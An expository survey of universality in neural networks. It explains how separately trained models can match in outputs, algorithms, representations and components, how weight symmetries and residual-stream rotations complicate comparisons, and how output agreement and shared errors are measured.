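# Functional, algorithmic, representational and implementation universality in neural networks

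## Four senses in which two networks can do the same thing

Universality is the degree to which separately trained neural networks are alike in a stated respect. The respect matters because two networks may give identical answers but compute them differently, or hold the same information but use it differently. Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, distinguish four respects in which networks can match: their outputs, the steps of their computation, the information they hold along the way, and the jobs of their individual parts.

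### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list for the next layer. In the simplest kind of layer, each number in the new list is the output, or activation, of one neuron. The neuron multiplies its inputs $x$ by learned weights $w$, sums the results, adds a constant $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, which gives $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. A layer's activations over a set of inputs to the network make up a representation.

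Most current language models are transformers, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Besides layers of neurons, transformers have attention heads. A head weights each earlier token by its relevance to the current one, then copies information from the tokens with high weights to the current token.

Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in this process, such as the starting weights. Changing only the seed is the smallest change researchers usually make between two networks, and it is enough to make training produce different weights.

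A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) treats a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Features and neurons need not match one to one. For example, the paper describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task. In InceptionV1, for example, the incoming connections of a car detector make it respond to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. To check that a task depends on a particular part of the network, researchers ablate that part, which means they remove it or overwrite its activations, and measure the effect on the task.

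### The universality hypothesis

Networks that start from different random weights often perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether such networks are also alike internally. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture, based on AlexNet, from different random weights. The four networks scored between 58.65% and 58.84% on held-out images. They could have scored so similarly because they had all learned the same features, or because four quite different sets of features happened to work equally well.

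Li and colleagues used the term convergent learning for cases where different networks learn largely the same features, either one by one or as groups that span the same low-dimensional space. They found that only some features appeared reliably in several networks. Groups of neurons in different networks often spanned a common space, but the individual neurons divided that space up differently.

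Five years later Olah and colleagues made this into a general hypothesis, the last of three claims they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Including circuits made the claim much stronger, because the connections between features must then recur along with the features. As evidence, which they called anecdotal, the researchers offered two families of low-level features, one that detects curves and one that detects boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas. They had seen both families in several image classifiers of different design, and in classifiers trained on a different collection of photographs.

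Olah and colleagues also explained why correlated neurons, which Li and colleagues had used as evidence, cannot settle whether networks learn the same features. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would be active on many of the same photographs even though they are different features. To show universality convincingly, researchers would have to establish what several features are, find them in many models, and then find the same pattern of weights between them. Olah and colleagues had modelled their three claims on the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and they noted that Schwann's third was badly wrong.

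The hypothesis matters because explaining a network is slow. If it holds, an explanation of one network carries over to others, and researchers could compile the periodic table of visual features that Olah and colleagues imagine. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues compare this to a world where every species had cells with entirely different organelles, so studying cells in general would make little sense.

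Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that taking small networks apart by hand is a good route to understanding large ones only if the findings transfer. Otherwise, the effort should go into automated methods that work directly on the models people use. The question also interests researchers outside interpretability. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count behaviour that recurs across systems among five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging, though they focus mainly on training rather than particular circuits.

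### Outputs, steps, information and parts

"The same features and circuits" still leaves open what has to match. Ordinary computer programs show the problem more clearly than networks do, because anyone can read them. Take two programs that sort numbers. Insertion sort goes through the list one item at a time and slides each item into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Given the list 5, 2, 4, 1, they pass through these states:

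- Insertion sort: 5 2 4 1 → 2 5 4 1 → 2 4 5 1 → 1 2 4 5
- Merge sort: 5 2 | 4 1 → 2 5 | 1 4 → 1 2 4 5

Insertion sort and merge sort always produce the same sorted list, so no one could tell from the output alone which program had run. But they do different amounts of work. On 1,000 different numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort never needs more than 8,977 for a list of that length.

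The standard names for these kinds of sameness come from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). Functional universality, also called computational universality, concerns whether networks or parts of them map the same inputs to the same outputs. The paper's example is whether two language models make the same next-token predictions. The two sorting programs match perfectly in this sense.

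Algorithmic universality concerns whether networks compute a given function by the same steps. Gurnee and colleagues use sorting as an example, asking whether a transformer that learns to sort strings always learns the same algorithm. It need not, because different algorithms, such as insertion sort and merge sort, produce the same sorted output.

Representational universality is the degree to which the networks' internal activations carry similar information. For example, Gurnee and colleagues ask whether every network represents a token's absolute position in the text, such as fifth or five-hundredth. How the information is arranged also matters. Just before the final step, both sorting programs hold the same four numbers in memory, but insertion sort has already established that 4 comes before 5, while merge sort has not yet compared them.

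Implementation universality concerns whether individual components in different networks do the same specialised job. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Gurnee and colleagues also mention successor heads, which step from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "two" to "three", and neurons that respond to French text. A shared component is weak evidence for a shared method, since the sorting programs could well share a small routine that compares two numbers even though they use it in different algorithms.

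The senses overlap in some cases. A neuron is the last node of a small subnetwork made up of everything upstream that feeds into it. If two neurons in different models are active on the same inputs, their subnetworks compute the same output, so Gurnee and colleagues also count universal neurons as a simple case of functional universality. "Functionally the same" can therefore refer to two whole models or to two neurons inside them, and a claim that doesn't specify which is hard to assess.

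Gurnee and colleagues also stress that each of the four is usually a matter of degree. Two computations can be formally isomorphic, so that relabeling the parts of one gives exactly the other, or they can share only a general motif, with many possibilities in between. Two language models might agree on the most likely next token nine times out of ten, and whether that makes them "the same" depends on the purpose of the comparison. Similarity between components is also a matter of degree. Gurnee and colleagues classed between 1% and 5% of neurons as universal across models that differed only in seed, but they acknowledge that no principle determines where to put the threshold.

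### What the four senses owe to Marr

Gurnee and colleagues liken their scheme to the levels of analysis of David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) gives the usual three. The computational level covers a system's goal, inputs and outputs. The algorithmic or representational level covers the representations and procedures that achieve the goal, and the implementation level covers how these are realised in physical matter or software. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) illustrated the idea with a formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that roughly carries out the formula, and a silicon chip built to do the same. The three have the same function at the most general level, although their materials have nothing in common.

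Marr's levels do not match the four senses exactly, and the mismatches explain some of the confusion in later work. Marr put algorithms and representations on one level, whereas Gurnee and colleagues separate them. An earlier version, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, but the extra one covered the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, between the algorithm and the hardware. Separating algorithms from representations is useful for neural networks because researchers can measure how similar two layers' activations are without knowing the algorithm that produced them.

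Marr wanted the top level of analysis to cover more than matching outputs. Poggio recalls that an earlier scheme had a level called behaviour, which Marr insisted on replacing with computation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines the question at this level as what problem the system is solving and what the ideal solution would be. Functional universality is arguably closer to the behaviour level that Marr rejected, because it compares outputs without considering the problem being solved.

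Researchers also disagree about where representations belong. Ku and colleagues, like Gurnee and colleagues, place induction heads under implementation. But Ku and colleagues also place the analysis of representational geometry there, and keep the algorithmic level for representations and processes that researchers infer from a model's behaviour. So the same similarity score between two layers could count as evidence about implementation in one paper and about representation in another.

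A deeper difficulty is deciding what the levels describe. Hamrick and Mohamed apply them to a learning system as its designers see it, with the learning rule as the algorithm and the network architecture as part of the implementation. By that account, two networks that differ only in seed match on all three levels, regardless of what each has learned. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns of a different problem when the levels are applied to the trained network itself. Without some interpretation of what the network has learned, the only available "algorithm" is the forward pass, the fixed sequence of calculations from input to output. In that trivial sense, any two networks with the same architecture run the same algorithm with different weights. A useful claim of algorithmic universality needs a coarser description of the steps, but whether two networks match can depend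 on how coarse the description is. For example, insertion sort and merge sort use different procedures, but a loose enough description of either is that it compares pairs of numbers and rearranges the list.

### Strong and weak universality

A second distinction concerns how much may vary between networks. Chughtai and colleagues define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are common principles to discover, but that each model implements them with features and circuits that are "somewhat arbitrary".

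Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, keep this outline and change the details. Their strong form covers only "core" features and circuits, so a network with all the usual features and a few peculiar ones would refute the earlier strong form but not theirs. In their weak form, models generally converge on analogous solutions, while the specifics vary with factors such as training settings, seed and architecture. This is more hopeful than saying the specifics are arbitrary, because researchers might learn to predict which features appear if the architecture determines them, but not if the variation comes from the seed alone.

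The distinction between the strong and weak versions can apply within each of the four senses rather than adding a fifth, because it concerns how closely the things being compared must match, whatever they are. The hypothetical cases below extend the distinction in this way.

| Sense | A weak match | A strong match |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Both language models continue a repeated phrase correctly, with different probabilities | Both give every possible next token the same probability |
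| Algorithmic | Both networks sort by merging, but cut the list at different places | Both make the same cuts and the same comparisons |
| Representational | Both encode absolute position, one along a straight line and the other along a curve | Both encode it along a curve of the same shape |
| Implementation | Both have induction heads, in different numbers and layers | Every induction head in one has a counterpart in the same layer of the other |

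Two networks can match strongly in one sense and weakly in another. Chughtai and colleagues report something like this for small networks trained on algebraic tasks, which all followed one general algorithm but used different building blocks. They took the result as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Bereska and Gavves reach the same conclusion in their review, but they cite Chughtai and colleagues for it, so their review is not independent confirmation.

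Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define weak and strong universality differently again. Weak universality means that networks converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if they encode these in different representations. Strong universality means that the representations themselves converge towards a shared, canonical form. They find support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, tasks and scales. They find less support for the strong form, since the evidence comes mostly from representational similarity scores, and recent studies have found those results fragile. They add that if only the weak form holds, even a complete account of one model may not generalise to others.

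The difference in wording affects which form of universality the same evidence supports. Chughtai and colleagues define strong universality by shared features and circuits, so it predicts findings such as curve detectors that recur in several image classifiers. Barez and colleagues count recurring features and circuits in favour of the weak form. Their strong form is not strictly stronger than their weak one, since two networks could hold the same information in the same arrangement at some layer and process it differently from there on. The definitions of Chughtai and colleagues are easier to use for comparing two particular networks, because they do not tie "strong" to representations and "weak" to algorithms, so each of the four senses can be tested separately.

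## Fixing the comparison and the differences to ignore

Before comparing two networks, a researcher has to settle which of the four senses of universality to test, which inputs to use, and what differs between the networks. The sense determines what to record. For example, testing functional universality requires only the networks' outputs, while testing representational universality requires the activations of particular layers.

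Whether two networks count as the same can depend on the inputs used to compare them. For example, a network that computes $x$ and one that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, agree on every positive input and disagree on every negative one. A few unusual inputs can also distort a comparison of activations. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models on 627 sentences and left out the first token of each sentence, because in most of the models that token had activations orders of magnitude larger than those of the other tokens, which inflated the similarity scores.

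### What varies between the networks

Gurnee and colleagues sort the possible differences into three groups. Differences in the model include its seed, size and architecture. Differences in the data include the amount, the order and the mix of content. Differences in training include the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Many pairs described as differing only in seed also saw their training data in a different order.

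Gurnee and colleagues compared models that differed only in seed because they wanted the conditions most favourable to universality. Larger differences between models would presumably leave fewer matching neurons, so the seed-only result is a rough upper bound. The measurements by de Varda and colleagues fit this reasoning. They matched individual coordinates of the small model Pythia-160M with those of other language models. The correlation averaged 0.27 across all pairs and was highest, at 0.30, for a second Pythia-160M with a different seed.

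The bound is rough because it assumes which changes are small, and it applies only to networks trained separately from scratch. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can be much more alike than two trained from different seeds. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, found that between 96.2% and 100% of internal coordinates kept their positions across such fine-tuned models. A low similarity score between networks that differ only in seed is therefore a reason to expect little similarity after larger changes, but a high score doesn't show whether the similarity would survive them.

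### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Some differences between two sets of weights have no effect on what the network computes. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. Two small networks with two neurons each show how this works:

- Network A: $3\,\text{ReLU}(2x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$
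- Network B: $\text{ReLU}(-x) + 6\,\text{ReLU}(x)$

The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so we can swap B's neurons without changing its output. Doubling a number before or after ReLU gives the same result, so $\text{ReLU}(2x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, and A's first term is $3 \times 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) = 6\,\text{ReLU}(x)$. The two networks therefore compute the same function. For example, both give 12 at $x = 2$ and 1 at $x = -1$. But their first neurons are never active on the same input, so comparing neurons by position would suggest that the networks have nothing in common.

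Reordering works in any layer whose nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the neurons, then $P\sigma(z) = \sigma(Pz)$. A layer with incoming weights $W_1$, constants $b$ and outgoing weights $W_2$ therefore computes the same function after the change

$$W_1 \to P W_1, \qquad b \to P b, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 P^\top.$$

Rescaling, unlike reordering, depends on the activation function $\sigma$. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by $\alpha > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's output unchanged if $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\sigma(z)$. ReLU meets this condition, but GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, does not, so neurons that use GELU can only be reordered.

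*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes the symmetries that attention heads have. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so the order of the heads is arbitrary. Within a head, the query and key matrices affect where it attends only through their product, so an invertible change to one has no effect if a change to the other cancels it. The same holds for the two matrices that determine what the head copies.

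### Rotating the residual stream

Each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token, and adds its output to it. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that rotating or reflecting this list leaves the model unchanged under certain conditions, and they used this result to compress language models.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and holds $(3, 4)$, and a neuron reads it with weights $(2, 1)$. The neuron receives $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 10$. Rotating both the stream and the weights by a quarter turn changes them to $(-4, 3)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and the neuron still receives $(-4) \times (-1) + 3 \times 2 = 10$.

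In general, let $x$ be the stream as a row of numbers and $Q$ the matrix of a rotation, so that $QQ^\top$ is the identity. The rotated stream is $xQ$. Changing the reading weights from $W_{\text{in}}$ to $Q^\top W_{\text{in}}$ cancels the rotation:

$$(xQ)(Q^\top W_{\text{in}}) = xW_{\text{in}}.$$

Every layer then does the same internal computation as before. Its writing weights change from $W_{\text{out}}$ to $W_{\text{out}}Q$, so that its output is rotated in the same way as the rest of the stream. The weights that turn tokens into numbers also gain a factor of $Q$, and the weights that produce the final predictions gain a factor of $Q^\top$. The predictions stay the same although every coordinate of the stream has changed.

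Normalisation complicates this. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before reading it. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. With LayerNorm the order matters, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. For example, a quarter turn takes $(3, 4)$ to $(-4, 3)$, and LayerNorm turns both into $(-1, 1)$. Applying LayerNorm first and then rotating gives $(-1, -1)$ instead. The subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and an arbitrary rotation moves that direction.

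Both methods usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which ties the gains to particular coordinates. Researchers can restore the full freedom by folding the gains into the reading weights and, for LayerNorm, the subtraction into the writing weights. Ashkboos and colleagues and Sweeney between them give these conditions:

| Normalisation | Changes to the stream's coordinates that leave the model intact |
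|---|---|
| RMSNorm, gains left in place | Reordering them and flipping the sign of any of them |
| LayerNorm, left in place | Reordering them and flipping all the signs together |
| Either, after folding | Any rotation or reflection |

Sweeney measured how much accuracy is lost when sign flips are ignored. He took a small set of weight changes that adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and moved it to a copy of the model with reordered and sign-flipped coordinates. Accuracy was 0.945 in the original model. In the copy, it was 0.944 when he applied both the reordering and the sign flips to the weight changes, but 0.523 when he applied only the reordering.

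### Privileged bases

A comparison cannot ignore rotations inside a layer of neurons, because rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. If two neurons receive $(1, 2)$, ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, and a quarter turn afterwards gives $(-2, 1)$. If the quarter turn comes first, ReLU receives $(-2, 1)$ and returns $(0, 1)$, and no later weights can recover the lost 2. The layer's coordinate directions are special because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

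*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such a set of coordinates a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with it, but they often don't. The paper's example of a non-privileged basis is the residual stream, where features could lie in any direction. A one-to-one comparison therefore makes sense for neurons, but in the residual stream a researcher would normally fit a rotation first or use a similarity score that ignores rotation.

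Trained transformers do not quite follow this theory. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the stream's coordinates are not arbitrary in practice, and tentatively attributed this privileged basis to Adam, the usual optimiser, which scales the updates for each weight separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) tested this explanation on small language models. The privileged basis did not appear when the models were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no such scaling. So the training method can favour some coordinates even though the architecture allows rotation.

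### Matching networks by their weights

If two networks have learned the same thing but with their neurons in a different order, the right permutation should bring their weights close together. A common test is to average the weights and check whether the resulting network still works. Averaging A and B with their neurons in the original order gives a network that outputs 2 at $x = 2$, where both originals output 12. If we swap B's neurons before averaging, the output is 13.5, and if we also rescale them, it is exactly 12.

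Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, applied this idea to full-sized networks. They measured success by the loss barrier, the largest rise in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a straight line between the two sets of weights $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$:

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\Theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big).$$

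Trying every permutation is impossible, because even a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about $10^{3498}$. The weight-matching method instead holds all layers but one fixed and finds the reordering of that layer that brings the two networks' weights closest together. It repeats this for each layer until no reordering brings them closer. The method needs no data and takes seconds to minutes.

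Weight matching completely removed the barrier between wide versions of ResNet, a standard image classifier, trained on small photographs. Permutation reduced the barrier by 67% on the much larger ImageNet collection. Barriers remained between narrow networks and between networks early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a case in which no permutation removes the barrier, so success depends on the solutions that training tends to find as well as on the architecture. A zero barrier is good evidence that the matched neurons do similar jobs, since their averages can replace them. The evidence for a difference is weaker when a barrier remains, because the search may have missed a better permutation.

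Transformers also needed rotations. Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models and measured a barrier of 4.35 without alignment. Learning the best permutations directly from the loss reduced it to 1.58, and also learning a rotation of the residual stream reduced it to 0.41. The same method reduced the barrier to zero for small image transformers. Weight matching fitted a rotation that looked largely arbitrary, and the learning stage corrected it only slightly.

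### Do features recur only up to rotation?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind, that transformers with the same architecture compute the same function but in residual-stream coordinates that differ by a random rotation. McCann tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a 71-million-parameter language model, and on a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters trained on bracket sequences.

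McCann's main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent activations as a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder detects which features are active, and its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per active feature. McCann trained one on the first Pythia seed, applied it to the other seeds, and scored the rebuilt activations by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the mean. Scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and were negative in all the later layers.

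He then fitted a rotation to each pair of networks. With $A_0$ and $A_N$ as the two networks' centred activations on the same inputs, the orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix

$$R = \arg\min_{O} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F,$$

where $O$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. After this one correction, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

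To see whether the rotations were random, McCann measured their distance from the identity matrix $I$, which represents no rotation. For $d$ coordinates, $\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R)$, where the trace $\text{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so with 512 coordinates the distance should be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. The average was 31.99. The rotation angles also matched those of random rotations. The distance from the fitted matrix to the nearest reordering of the coordinates, without sign changes, is more telling because a random reordering would also pass the first two tests. That distance was 29.6, as expected for a random rotation.

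These results support the idea that the coordinates are close to arbitrary. They are much weaker evidence that the features are the same, because two networks with unrelated features could also have randomly oriented coordinates. The recovered scores don't establish that the features are the same either, because the small model's autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that aligned only the mean and covariance might therefore account for most of the recovery.

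A more direct test checks whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after, depending on the layer. Correlations this low still leave a lot unexplained, although McCann calls what remains a small residual.

Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotation. In the middle layers, at least 99% of decoder directions had a close match in another seed's autoencoder before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction). Randomly rotated directions in 512 dimensions should be nearly perpendicular. McCann explains this by saying that only the encoder reads from a rotated frame, but it is unclear why the rotation wouldn't also affect the decoder. The directions might match for another reason, such as the autoencoders having started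 from the same random weights and kept some of that resemblance.

The weights did not match either. For the small model, McCann searched over reorderings, rescalings and rotations, but the mean squared difference in the worst-matched weight matrix never fell below 0.26, against a preset threshold of 0.001. Predictions from one network about the effects of ablating each component in the others correlated with the actual effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the networks' outputs nearly agreed. The networks were therefore not rotated copies of one another. McCann tested nothing larger than Pythia-70m and leaves the question open for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

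De Varda and colleagues' results suggest that the rotation is not completely random. In all 12 of their model pairs, the original coordinates matched slightly better than randomly rotated ones, with an average correlation of 0.27 against 0.25. In Pythia models, this advantage was close to zero before training and grew mostly late in training. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) predicts privileged coordinates in a transformer's neurons and attention heads but not in the residual stream, so even a small advantage in the residual stream counts against it. In practice, the advantage is too small to justify matching residual coordinates one by one, since the best rotation de Varda and colleagues could fit matched far better than the original coordinates.

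## Comparing what the networks output

Outputs are easier to compare than internal activations because their coordinates have fixed meanings. If a classifier's third output is its probability for "cat", the third output means the same in every network trained with that list of classes, so we can compare outputs without first undoing a reordering or rotation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that many measures of functional similarity also work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

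### Accuracy and disagreement

The crudest test of functional universality is the accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of inputs that two networks get right. Two networks with no gap may still disagree on every input, if each is right only on the half that the other gets wrong. Networks that differ only in seed usually pass this test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) recounts that Picard (2021) found a standard deviation of only 0.1% in ImageNet accuracy across 50 seeds.

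The disagreement rate compares the networks' answers one input at a time. If $\hat{y}_A(x_i)$ and $\hat{y}_B(x_i)$ are the two answers to input $i$ of $N$, it is

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_A(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_B(x_i)\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the answers differ and 0 otherwise. The error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ limit how large or small it can be:

$$|e_A - e_B| \le d \le \min(e_A + e_B,\, 1).$$

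Two ten-class classifiers that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of inputs. They disagree on 20% if they err on entirely different inputs, and on none if they make exactly the same mistakes.

### Correcting for chance

A better starting point is the agreement we would expect from two classifiers whose errors are independent. In the example, both are right on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of inputs and both are wrong on 1%. If errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they give the same wrong answer one time in nine, which adds about 0.1%. The expected agreement is therefore about 81.1%. The corrected score is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the classifiers fill. If they actually agree on 95% of inputs, it is

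$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.95 - 0.811}{1 - 0.811} \approx 0.74.$$

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called CAPA. In its simplest version, a score of 0 means that two networks agree as often as independent classifiers would, and 1 means that they always agree.

The score depends heavily on how chance agreement is calculated. Cohen's kappa, an older measure, uses the same formula but computes expected agreement only from how often each classifier gives each answer. If both give all ten answers equally often, expected agreement is 10%, and the score in the example rises to 0.94. Even classifiers with independent errors would score 0.79, because both are usually right. Error consistency, another common measure, adjusts for accuracy but counts two different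 wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues note that two models that are always wrong, in different ways, would get a perfect score.

CAPA avoids both problems, but a single number still can't show how the errors overlap. The two classifiers could reach 95% agreement by both being wrong on 7.5% of inputs and always giving the same wrong answer there. They could also reach it by being wrong on the same 10% of inputs and giving the same wrong answer on half of them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure joint failure and error agreement separately. Joint failure is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and error agreement is how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. In the first case, joint failure is 0.6 and error agreement is 1. In the second, joint failure is 1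 and error agreement is 0.5.

### Comparing probabilities

Comparing only the top answers ignores confidence. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that assign probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) to two options. Their top answers differ, although their predictions are almost identical. Models that assign (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) agree on the top answer, but the first is nearly certain and the second is close to guessing.

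The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and with this logarithm its unit is the bit. It is about 0.001 bits for the nearly identical pair and 0.89 bits for the other. The order matters, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the second pair gives 2.26 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

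$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

For the second pair it is 0.27 bits in either order. Neither divergence corrects for accuracy, so two models that are confident and right on most inputs will look similar even if they make different mistakes.

The full version of CAPA also uses probabilities, replacing observed agreement with the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own distribution. Two identical models that always give two options a probability of 0.5 each would agree half the time, as expected by chance, and score 0. CAPA is therefore better suited to measuring shared mistakes than to checking whether two distributions are equal.

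For language models, KL divergence also shows how similarity changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token predictions of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five seeds for each size. Predictions from different seeds became more alike between training steps 16 and 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Prediction error fell throughout, so models can get closer to the data without getting closer to one another. These results are averages across words. Predictions for common words converged well, but those for rare words ended further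 apart than at the start.

A divergence in bits is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide a scale in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each of 10,000 texts and estimated the divergences from these probabilities. Because the probabilities are for whole texts, the method also works for models that tokenize text differently.

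| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|
| Different seeds of Pythia-410M | about 0.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Two models of the same type, such as Llama 3 | 0.95 (median) |
| Two models drawn from all types | 2.2 (median) |

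The rows use different sets of models, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the outputs of Pythia-410M models trained with different seeds are much closer to each other than those of typical pairs of published models, even pairs of the same type.

### Shared errors among language models

Most evidence on how much current language models agree comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices among the wrong options. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Pairs from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the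 researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions accounted for little of this trend.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. Faulty answer keys can also inflate agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question in which all four models tested chose D, while the official answer was B. Faulty keys could explain part of the trend with accuracy, because as models make fewer real mistakes,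 bad keys account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

Two later results suggest that tempting options and mistakes in answer keys do not fully explain shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used numerical estimates, which offer no wrong options. The average errors of 15 small models on each question still had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

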